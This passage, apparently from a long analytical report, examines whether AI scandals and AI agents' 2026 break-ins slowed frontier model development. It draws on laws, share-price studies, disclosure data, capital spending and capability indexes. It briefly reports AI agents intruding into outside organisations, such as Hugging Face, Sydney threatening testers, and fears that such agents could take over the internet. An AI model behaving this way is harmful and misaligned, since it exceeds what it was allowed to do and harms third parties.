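| White House accord | No | Set up safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
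| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

None of these measures requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. An auditor's critical report could embarrass a company into a delay, and writing reports takes staff time away from other work, but both effects are probably small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which is little for a company like OpenAI that raised more than $100 billion in March.

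The break-ins didn't cause most of these laws either. California's law was in force before the break-ins became public, and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face disclosure, but the legislature had started work on it earlier. The break-ins may have more effect on how strictly officials enforce the laws, because companies will now have to report ones they might once have kept quiet for months.

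Amodei wants a federal law that would let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He also wants the law to let states go further in most areas, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already, with little preparation, force companies to slow down. Either kind of order could delay a frontier model far more directly than the accord or the state laws.

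### Incidents or forecasts?

On one reading, the break-ins made the delays possible. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, partly because competitors might carry on. Nine months later, it delayed its next model without waiting for competitors to do the same. The break-ins happened between these two decisions, and Amodei named the most serious break-in as a reason to slow down.

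On the other reading, forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do were enough to cause the delays and pauses. OpenAI had written its rule about pausing before Astra existed. When employees of leading AI labs called for preparations to slow down, OpenAI replied that AI might someday speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control the pace. In early November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Many forecasters then moved their predictions earlier (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*), and Anthropic announced its delay within weeks.

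The two readings overlap, because people used the incidents as evidence for the forecasts. Amodei admitted that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, might be able to take over the entire internet. The break-in made that forecast harder to dismiss, and the rapid progress may be why the break-in wasn't seen as an ordinary security failure.

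The break-in clearly caused OpenAI's July stoppage and probably caused the September halt. The August pause had two causes, each enough on its own, so without the break-in it might have been shorter but would probably still have happened. The forecasts look more important in Anthropic's delay, and the break-in was at most one reason among several.

The incidents that caused delays might have done so even without public condemnation. OpenAI's engineers had to secure their systems whether or not the press criticized the company, and they would probably have stopped the risky jobs even if the attack had stayed secret. Publicity mattered more at Anthropic, which searched its own test runs only after OpenAI's announcement, though a private warning from OpenAI might have had the same effect.

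## What studies of many incidents find

Most of the cases so far cover one company in one week. Several research teams have averaged over many AI incidents or compared many companies at once, so chance affects their results less. But their samples often leave out the companies that build frontier models. A developer builds an AI system, while a deployer uses one in its own business, and some companies, such as Google, do both. If a bank's shares fall because it used a faulty system, that is weak evidence of how a scandal would affect a developer of frontier models.

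### How far share prices fall

Song, Deng and Wang (2025) studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the companies lost market value on average. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Losses were largest after failures of accuracy, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

The average loss is the most reliable of these results because it uses all 120 cases. The ranking of the four kinds of failure is less reliable because each kind would have only 30 cases if they were evenly spread. If a share's three-day abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, an average over 30 cases has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Accuracy failures would then have to lower returns by about 1.8 points more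 than safety failures before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The finding that smaller companies lose more fits the bankruptcy of Character.AI. But small companies would lose more in percentage terms even if investors judged all companies equally, because the same costs are a larger share of their value. Among hacked companies, Maréchal and colleagues found in one of their statistical models that larger companies lost less, but size explained little of the variation.

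The larger losses in recent years could mean investors now take AI failures more seriously. Companies also rely on AI for more of their business than they used to, so the same failure can put more revenue at risk. In either case, the small losses in 2023 are a poor basis for predicting losses in 2027.

In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger loss at five US financial companies. The companies' average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) after AI incidents was −21.04%, about three times Alphabet's abnormal loss on the day of Bard's telescope error.

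Five companies are too few to make the average loss of 21.04% reliable. One company could account for most of the loss. If four had lost 5% and the fifth 85.2%, the average would be the same. Even without such an extreme case, the margin of error would be large. If the losses had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error would be 30/√5, or about 13 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 58% to a gain of 16%.

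It is also unclear how much of the fall the incidents caused. Durongkadej and colleagues found that financial companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than those without. The incidents may have weakened the companies, but struggling companies may also be more likely to deploy poorly tested systems, and their shares may be falling for other reasons.

The rest of the financial industry lost only 0.13% over three days. That average covers many more companies, though it still depends on what happened at the same five. For comparison, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck studied 526 AI-related announcements that large European companies made between 2015 and 2024, and found that the companies' shares lost an average of 0.176% in the three days around an announcement. American financial firms lost slightly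 less than that, on average, when another company had an AI incident, so investors evidently didn't conclude that AI was dangerous for banks in general.

### The comparison with cyber incidents

Researchers have studied hacks and data breaches for much longer than AI incidents. As with many AI incidents, outsiders learn of a technical failure and have to guess what it will cost. Maréchal and colleagues found an average loss of about 0.9% for cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022, and the median loss for a US-listed company was $123 million.

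The 0.9% loss looked highly significant until the researchers corrected for the affected stocks moving together and becoming more volatile. Any study of AI incidents faces the same problems, probably more severely, because a few technology companies account for a large share of the incidents and their stocks respond to much of the same news.

Losses were clearer for some cyber incidents, with companies losing an average of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, after data breaches and 5.2% after incidents in the health sector. The researchers found no significant effect from ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. They also did not find that financial companies were more sensitive than others, which is another reason to doubt that a typical bank loses 21% after an AI incident.

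The best-known AI scandals seem to have hurt share prices more than the average cyber incident. Alphabet's abnormal return was between −6% and −7% on the day of Bard's error and about −5% in the week of the Gemini images. But these cases are famous partly because Alphabet's shares fell so far. The cyber average includes hundreds of incidents that few people remember, so it may be a better guide to what an ordinary AI incident costs.

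### What companies tell their investors

US companies must report material cyberattacks in a dedicated section of Form 8-K, the filing they use for urgent news. No equivalent rule covered AI incidents during the period that Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) studied in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They matched 307 of 1,389 AI Incident Database entries, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's filings from the 12 months after it.

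| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about that technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The seven incidents in the top two rows mostly involved large costs or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property website, reported charges of roughly $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and resell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment after it suspended its Cruise subsidiary's self-driving cars. None of the 57 generative AI errors or the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content led to a specific disclosure. Bard's telescope error and Gemini's historical images fall roughly into these categories.

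Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar result in a much larger sample. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After another 23 incidents, a company revised an existing risk warning to refer to the technology, product or harm involved. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its warnings without mentioning that an agent had already caused a problem.

General warnings have become much more common. In 50% of incidents over the whole period, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved, but that share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The 50% is also this high partly because the researchers divided risks into 24 types. If a warning about any AI harm had counted, the overall figure would have been 26%.

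Companies may say little about incidents because most incidents cost them little. A cost that is material for a small company may also be trivial for a large one. General Motors' $478 million would have been less than 1% of Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues observed only what companies disclosed, so they can't rule out hidden losses. But a listed developer is unlikely to have hidden a loss large enough to change its plans for training new models, because companies can face legal liability for misleading investors.

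A company's share price seems to fall less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this finding to *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Jiang, Neyland and colleagues, 2026). Investors who read the disclosure may already have been paying less for the shares. In that case the risk did lower the share price, but an event study would miss the effect because it came before the incident.

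Company size could also explain the weaker reaction. Eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, account for 87% of the disclosed incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample. If small companies lose more after AI failures, as Song, Deng and Wang found, losses would be smaller after incidents with a prior warning even if nobody read the warnings.

### Do investors demand higher returns for AI risk?

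Event studies measure how prices respond to bad news. Asset-pricing studies test whether investors pay less for shares exposed to a risk even before any bad news, which raises those shares' average returns. If so, economists call the risk "priced", and it makes raising money more expensive for exposed companies all the time, not only in the week of a scandal.

Investors usually demand extra returns only for risks that affect much of the market, because they can limit their exposure to any single company's troubles by spreading their money over many companies. A scandal can therefore seriously damage one developer even if investors don't demand extra returns for AI risk in general.

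Shen, who found that only news about misinformation was reliably linked to US share returns, worked in four steps.

1. From 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2016 and 2025, Shen selected 7,787 that contained both AI terms and risk terms.
2. Software sorted these into recurring topics, which Shen matched to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. Four kinds produced a usable daily index of news coverage: misinformation, privacy and security, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.
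3. For each share, Shen estimated how strongly its returns moved with unexpected changes in each index.
4. Shen then compared the later returns of the most and least sensitive shares.

The shares most sensitive to the misinformation index outperformed the least sensitive by about 0.5% a month, or roughly 6% a year, after adjustments for other known influences on returns. With four indexes, one could easily look important by chance, but this result was statistically significant in all 30 versions of the main test and in the years before ChatGPT. Those versions reuse the same share prices, so they are not independent confirmations.

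The index's name is misleading, because its peaks came mainly from coverage of AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets a rise in the index as a sign that policy is becoming clearer. Companies that invest heavily were the most sensitive to the index, which makes sense if uncertainty about future rules discourages investment. On this reading, investors were responding to the prospect of regulation, and false chatbot answers mattered to them only if they led to new laws.

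The study can't show that investors ignored most of the scandals since 2022. It produced no usable index for three kinds of risk: failures of AI safety, discrimination and toxic content, and harm from people's interactions with AI. These are the closest matches for, respectively, the agents' break-ins, Grok's praise of Hitler and the chatbot conversations linked to suicides. The articles also end in December 2025, before the break-ins.

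A different approach is to pick one day on which investors suddenly learned more about AI. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) chose the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which drew attention to the technology's promise and dangers. They compared US companies by their ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance risks.

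Companies in the lowest-scoring fifth had an average CAR of −2.9% from the day before the release to ten trading days after it, compared with about +1% for the highest-scoring fifth. This difference was much larger among companies more exposed to AI. It came mainly from the social part of the score, particularly its ratings for privacy and data security.

Ceccarelli and Wang explain the gap with a model of rare, serious losses. The yearly chance *p* that a company suffers one is:

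**p = p₀ + η · z · (1 − s)²**

Here *p₀* is the chance for a company that uses no AI, *z* is how much AI the company uses, and *s* is how well it manages social risks. Both *z* and *s* run from 0 to 1. The last term, *η*, sets how much danger AI adds at a company that manages those risks badly.

If *p₀* is 1% and *η* is 8%, both invented values, a company that uses as much AI as possible has a 6.1% chance of a serious loss with poor management (*s* = 0.2), 2.3% with moderate management (*s* = 0.6) and 1% with perfect management. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding very bad management. The share prices fit this pattern. The lowest-scoring fifth of companies did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth, and the differences among better-rated companies were small.

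A higher chance of loss lowers a company's value because investors expect smaller profits and demand a higher return for taking the risk. A company that earns $100 million a year is worth $1.25 billion to investors who require an 8% return. If they expect AI-related losses of $2 million a year, its value falls to $1.225 billion. If they also raise the required return to 8.2%, it falls to about $1.195 billion.

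The evidence favours the second explanation. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between low-scoring and high-scoring companies. But the price of options that pay out after a very large fall in a company's shares rose more for companies that managed social risks badly. Investors seem to have worried about rare disasters at these companies rather than lower ordinary profits.

The low-scoring companies fell behind again around 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Press reports at the time linked the decision to disagreements over AI safety. His removal is a useful second test because it raised doubts about how safely companies were managing AI without revealing anything new about what AI could do. It is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how trouble at a frontier developer affects other companies.

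Ceccarelli and Wang left technology companies out of their sample because they wanted to study the use of AI rather than its development. Their results therefore show how investors treated companies that might adopt AI, such as retailers, banks and manufacturers, but not whether investors became less willing to pay for the development of better models.

The release of ChatGPT was also not a scandal, and it happened on the same day for every company in the test, so any other news in those two weeks that hurt badly managed companies would have widened the gap. The second date reduces this concern, but two dates are still very few.

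Investors rewarded exposure to AI over the same two weeks. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) sorted companies by how many of their workers' tasks generative AI could affect. The most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% over ten trading days, which is about the same size as the penalty for a poor ESG score. Both studies compare companies with one another, so neither shows whether the market as a whole gained or lost from the news.

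The penalty didn't last. Ceccarelli and Wang calculated the return on a portfolio that bought low-scoring companies with high exposure to AI and bet against similar companies with high scores. It gained around 55% in 2023 and 2024. They see the gain as compensation for the risk of an AI disaster. Investors may instead have overreacted in 2022 and later corrected the mistake.

### Deployers and developers

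The estimates of short-term losses differ enormously, partly because they cover different companies and events.

| Study | Event | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Durongkadej and colleagues | AI incidents, five US financial companies | −21.04% |
| Durongkadej and colleagues | The same incidents, whole financial industry | −0.13% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | Cyber incidents | −0.89% (not significant after corrections) |
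| Keil and colleagues | AI announcements by European companies | −0.176% |
| Ceccarelli and Wang | ChatGPT's release, lowest-scoring companies | −2.9% |

None of these averages measures what an AI scandal costs a frontier developer. When an AI system fails, customers blame the deployer, which may have to close the business that relied on the system, as Zillow did. The system's developer may lose one contract or nothing. AI failures could therefore cost deployers a measurable amount while costing frontier developers too little to detect.

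The filings weakly support this explanation. Chincholikar and Chawla found 58 incidents in which the listed company had only developed the system, and none led to a disclosure of the incident or of a related legal case. There were two such disclosures among 14 incidents at companies that had only deployed the system, and five among 235 at companies that had done both. But with only seven disclosures among 307 incidents, a random group of 58 would include none of them about one time in four.

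General warnings show the opposite pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had warned of the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had provided the AI system, but in only 24% of those where they had only deployed it. This may be because developers know more about what can go wrong.

Many of the most important developers are missing from these studies. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. Some of these, such as scams by unknown people, had no identifiable company behind them. But OpenAI was involved in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, and Anthropic and X also ranked high among the unregistered companies.

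US law lets large companies stay private without publishing the reports that listed companies must file. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues call for Congress to reverse changes from 2012 that made this easier, and for listed companies to report AI incidents on Form 8-K. Anthropic went public too late for any of these studies to include its shares, though researchers can now follow its shares and filings. OpenAI is still private.

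Developers that were already listed have had too few scandals for researchers to detect a modest average loss. A researcher would need about 65 independent scandals to have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 0.9%, the size of the cyber estimate. With ten scandals, the average loss would have to be about 2.3% for the same chance of detection. These calculations assume that each developer's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% on an ordinary day, or 2.6% over three days.

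So an average loss of 1% or 2% in the listed developers' market value could easily have gone unnoticed. In September 2026, 2% of Alphabet's market value was roughly $80 billion, though a fall of that size would not have taken cash from the company.

Deployers' losses could still affect developers indirectly. A bank that loses money on a faulty AI system may buy less AI the next year, leaving the developer with less revenue to spend on training. None of these studies measured that effect, because they tracked share prices and filings, not developers' sales or compute budgets.

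## Investment, compute and capability over the same years

If scandals had made investors or managers cautious across the whole industry, spending on data centres and chips should have grown more slowly afterwards, and so should the abilities of the best models. Both have grown very fast since 2022, so a slowing effect would appear as a dip or a slower rise.

### Spending by the largest companies

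Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. These companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Their capital expenditure also covers warehouses and offices, but it is the best long record of what the field spends on compute. The totals below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 figure must be partly an estimate because the year isn't over.

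| Year | Capital expenditure | Change | AI scandals that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | Galactica |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | Bard's error, Sydney |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | Gemini's images, first Character.AI suit |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | Grok's extremist posts, suits against OpenAI |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% | Grok's deepfakes, the agents' break-ins |

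Spending fell only in 2023, and was weakest in the first half of that year. Amazon was building fewer warehouses after expanding too much during the pandemic, and Meta was cutting costs. Bard and Sydney were in the news in those months, but it was too soon for either scandal to have affected spending.

In 2023, the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew at a rate of roughly six times a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The field was buying far more AI chips while the hyperscalers spent less in total, which makes a scandal an even less likely cause of the lower spending.

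No later scandal coincided with a similar fall. In the first quarter of 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $130 billion, according to a Fortune newsletter by Goldman (2026). That is almost a third of what the hyperscalers spent in all of 2025.

The companies' spending plans for 2026 are a more direct test, because managers can revise a plan faster than they can cancel a building. In the spring, the four companies together expected to spend $695 billion to $725 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. By late October, a Fortune article on fears about AI spending put Amazon's plan at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion, Microsoft's at about $170 billion and Meta's at up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion. Between the spring and late October, OpenAI, Anthropic,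 Meta and Google had all disclosed break-ins by their AI agents.

The increase in spending doesn't necessarily mean more chips. Platformonomics notes that executives' main complaint had shifted from a lack of capacity to the soaring cost of components. Quarterly additions of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Bogaart and colleagues saw some signs that this growth was slowing further, but the change was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

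If spending falls in 2027, a shortage of cash may be the reason. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left from their operations after capital expenditure, was 13% lower in early 2026 than a year earlier. Epoch AI points out that it will reach zero or turn negative if spending stays on its current path. If a scandal happened to come just before a cut in spending, people could easily blame the scandal for the cut.

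### Private funding

Stanford's *AI Index* estimates that private investment in AI fell from about $103 billion in 2022 to $96 billion in 2023, while higher interest rates were reducing investment in startups of all kinds. But funding for generative AI, where the chatbot scandals happened, rose almost eightfold in 2023 to about $25 billion, and reached about $34 billion in 2024.

Since then, single deals have exceeded those yearly totals. OpenAI's March 2025 round, worth up to $40 billion, was larger than all generative AI funding in 2024, and its March 2026 round was three times as large. Anthropic's initial public offering then raised about $81 billion. These sums rule out a general refusal to fund AI companies, but they can't be used to detect a small effect from scandals, because a year's total depends on whether one or two companies happened to raise money in it.

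### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the most widely used single measure of what AI models can do. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, because the best models soon score close to 100% on any one test and can no longer be told apart. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

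The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Older scores can change as Epoch adds results or changes its method. GPT-4 scored 126 in Epoch's September 2026 data but 122 in the later figures shown on Globaia, a website about AI's acceleration.

The record score rose by about 6 points a year until late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. By the end of November 2026, Epoch's estimate had risen to 16.6 points a year, according to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

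New records usually followed scandals within weeks.

| Scandal | Next record on the index | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Roose's column on Sydney, 16 February 2023 | GPT-4 (126), 14 March | 26 days |
| Gemini's images, 21 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (127), 29 February | 8 days |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, 8 July 2025 | GPT-5 (150), 7 August | 30 days |
| Raine family's suit, 26 August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (150), 7 October | 42 days |
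| Grok's deepfakes, 6 January 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156), 5 February | 30 days |
| OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | None by 1 September | At least 42 days |

Short waits after a scandal show only that companies didn't hold back models that were nearly ready. OpenAI, for example, had finished training GPT-4 six months before Sydney's threats. If a scandal slowed research, that would appear later, as a longer gap between records.

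The longest gap between records began a month after the Sydney scandal, when GPT-4 set a record that lasted almost a year. Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it in February 2024. Rivals improved quickly in the meantime. Meta's best model scored 110 in February 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 120 in July. The record lasted because OpenAI had been far ahead and did not release anything much better, and there is no sign that Sydney was the reason.

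The gap between records in the summer of 2026 is a better candidate for a slowdown caused by a scandal. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model had beaten it by 1 September. By then the trend line had reached about 165.2, which put the record roughly ten weeks behind the trend. OpenAI had stopped some of its research in July and paused training in August, at least partly because of the break-in. These interruptions may have lengthened the gap.

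However, the gap had already lasted six weeks when OpenAI admitted responsibility. An earlier gap, from December 2024 to March 2025, lasted 104 days without any known safety pause. The shortfall was also temporary. GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and on 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, about 6 points above the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later.

High test scores don't guarantee that a model is equally good at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index can still show a change in the pace of progress, as long as the relation between test scores and real work stays about the same.

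### Pretraining loss

OpenAI published a second measure of progress in November 2026. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training teaches it to be an assistant. If the model gave the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, the loss for that piece is:

**loss = −log *p***

A prediction that is correct and certain has a loss of zero, and the loss rises as the model becomes less confident in the correct answer. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text, so a lower average means a better model.

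*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 of these models for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The faster period includes both the Grok deepfake investigations and the break-ins.

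This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining did not stall in 2026, but weaker evidence about the whole field. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The ECI rose by 27 points between the same two models, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

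Pretraining loss would also miss some of the delays that matter most here. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and even a much longer pause would have left the loss curve unchanged.

### How large a slowdown would show

At 14 points a year, the ECI record rises by about 0.27 points a week. If every developer in the world had stopped all work on new models for six weeks, the cost would have been:

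**14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points**

Individual records often land further from the trend than that. Epoch's 90% prediction interval, which should contain the next record nine times out of ten, reached 2.7 points below the trend in August 2025 and 3.6 points below it in December 2026. All AI developers would have had to stop making progress for about 10 to 13 weeks before a typical next record fell below that interval.

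Real delays are much smaller than a worldwide halt. Most affect one company and lower the record only until a rival catches up. Had Anthropic held back Claude Fable 5.2 in November, GPT-6.2 Astra would have set a similar record about a week later, roughly 0.3 points lower. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's trend has mostly been the trend of whichever company was leading, first OpenAI and then Anthropic. A long delay at a company in third place might not affect the record.

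Delaying only pretraining also sets progress back less than a full stop does. Ivanov studied 19 models that anyone can download and found that about half of their progress came from improvements outside pretraining. If the same is true of the leading models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a six-week halt to pretraining everywhere would set progress back by about 0.8 points.

| Hypothetical stoppage | Cost on the index |
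|---|---|
| One leading company for six weeks, with a rival a week behind | 0.3 points |
| Pretraining at every company for six weeks | 0.8 points |
| All development at every company for six weeks | 1.6 points |
| All development at every company for six months | 7 points |

Only the last of these would stand out clearly, so Anthropic's training delay, which began in November, is very unlikely ever to show up on the index.

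A steady slowdown is harder to detect than a sudden one. Suppose that fear of scandal had made progress 10% slower ever since September 2024. Without that fear, the index would have risen by 15.6 points a year instead of 14. Epoch would still have measured a straight line with a slope of 14, because a constant slowdown that was there from the start would not bend the line.

The spending figures have the same weakness. Growth rose from 56% to 73% to 87% in three years, so nobody would have noticed if growth in 2026 had been 5 percentage points lower, a difference of about $21 billion.

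The data rule out a large slowing effect. A scandal that halved spending or stopped the field for six months would be obvious in them. A large but steady effect could in principle be hidden in the trend, but that would mean the industry could otherwise have grown far faster, even though component prices were already soaring and the biggest buyers were running short of spare cash. The data are compatible with an effect of a few percent or a delay of a few weeks.

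Fast growth does not prove that scandals had no effect. OpenAI stopped work in the summer of 2026, in the same months that its pretraining was improving faster than ever. Something else, perhaps AI's help to AI researchers, sped progress up more than the stoppages slowed it down.

### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition to data centres threatens compute more directly than any chatbot scandal, because a council can stop a data centre from being built by refusing a permit. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition in the United States, reported in 2025 that opposition had helped block or delay $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months.

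Those sums are large next to the $416 billion hyperscalers spent in 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable because a project's value covers many years of construction. A delayed project may also still go ahead, and a company that loses one site can often build on another. Spending kept growing faster after 2025, so the opposition had not yet caused an overall shortage of places to build.

AI data centres have since become a national issue. Linford (2026) reports in *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout* that US voters approved about 38 of 44 proposed limits on them in the elections of 3 November 2026. In Perry, Ohio, 87% voted to make subsidised data centres post bonds as a financial guarantee. Nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres. In *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*, Linford (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis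 found 13 states had 70% of the capacity companies planned to add in the US in 2028, and that ten of those states were electing governors.

Two days after the midterm vote, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9% and the chipmaker AMD 17%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Estimates of the loss ranged from Linford's $1.8 trillion for the Nasdaq 100 to $3 trillion in Gioino's *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026). The lowest estimate is 18 times what Alphabet lost on the day of Bard's telescope error. Gioino also reported fears that new Democratic governors would pause construction.

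The election may not explain the whole fall. Shares had risen strongly the day before, when investors already knew most of the results. The Nasdaq had also lost about 7% since early October. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) adds that investors were worried about the high prices of AI shares, and that nobody had shown the election to be the only cause. Two weeks later, Anthropic still completed the largest flotation on record.

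Very little of this opposition seems to come from AI scandals. The objections Data Center Watch recorded were about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of open land. Republican officials complained more about tax breaks and strain on the power grid, and Democrats more about the environment. These complaints would apply equally to data centres that had nothing to do with AI. Opponents were also blocking projects more than a year before the public learned of the agents' break-ins. Similarly, xAI's opponents in Mississippi went to court over its gas turbines, not over Grok's posts.

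Scandals may still have added some votes against data centres. A local ballot on a data centre is one of the few ways a person can act on distrust of AI companies caused by Grok's deepfakes or a teenager's suicide. Nobody has measured how many people voted for such reasons, and a resident worried about an electricity bill may also dislike chatbots. Most new governors take office in January 2027, so any pause they order would mainly affect data centres planned for 2028 and later.

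## What the cases share, and why the effect has been small

Industry totals can't show a delay of a few weeks, so finding small effects requires looking at individual cases. In the table below, "none known" means there is no public evidence of an effect, though there may have been one.

| Case | Harm, and who bore it | Share price or funding | Product restriction | Effect on model development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
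| Galactica, 2022 | False science, for readers | None known | Meta withdrew the demo | None known |
| Bard's error, 2023 | A false fact, for readers | −6% to −7% in a day | None | None known |
| Sydney, 2023 | Threats and insults, for testers | About −2%, within chance | Shorter chats, soon relaxed | None known |
| Gemini's images, 2024 | Offence, for users and the public | About −5% in a week | No pictures of people for six months | None known |
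| Deepfakes before Grok, 2023–24 | Sexual images of Taylor Swift; a $25 million fraud on Arup | No known loss for a toolmaker | Microsoft closed loopholes | None known |
| Grok's extremist posts, 2025 | Abuse, for Jews and others | Valuation unchanged; one government deal delayed | Replies paused, instructions changed | None known |
| Meta's leaked rules, 2025 | Risk to children | Shares hardly moved | Teenagers lost access to AI characters | Some retraining of existing chatbots |
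| Character.AI, 2024–26 | Deaths and self-harm that families blame on its chatbots | Bankruptcy, with other causes | No open-ended chat for under-18s | None; it had left frontier research |
| Suits against OpenAI, 2025–26 | Deaths and delusions that families blame on ChatGPT | Valuation rose | Parental controls, age estimates | Extra training of GPT-5, no known delay |
| Grok's deepfakes, 2026 | Sexual images, for women and children | Raised $20 billion | Limits on editing photos of real people | None known |
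| Agents' break-ins, 2026 | Intrusions, for outside organisations | Alphabet about −5%, cause unclear; Anthropic raised $81 billion | Few needed | OpenAI paused research and training |

In ten of the eleven cases, the scandal is not known to have delayed a more capable model. Most of the companies responded by restricting a product. The financial losses also had little to do with how much harm was done. Alphabet's worst day followed a mistake about a telescope, while investors valued OpenAI's existing business 46% more highly after families had sued over deaths.

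Character.AI's bankruptcy and the break-ins that interrupted OpenAI's research are exceptions to the pattern, and an explanation of the small effect should also account for them. Eleven cases are too few to establish which of seven explanations is right, especially when the same few companies recur, but they are enough to show where each explanation fails.

### Investors care more about the race than the harm

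The Bard and Sydney cases are the best evidence that investors mainly punish signs of falling behind. Alphabet lost far more market value over Bard's small error than Microsoft did over Sydney's threats. After the Gemini images, Alphabet's shares recovered once Apple showed interest in Gemini.

Anthropic's training delay counts against this explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement and closed up 15.9%. If investors cared only about the race, a delay of at least six weeks should have lowered the share price.

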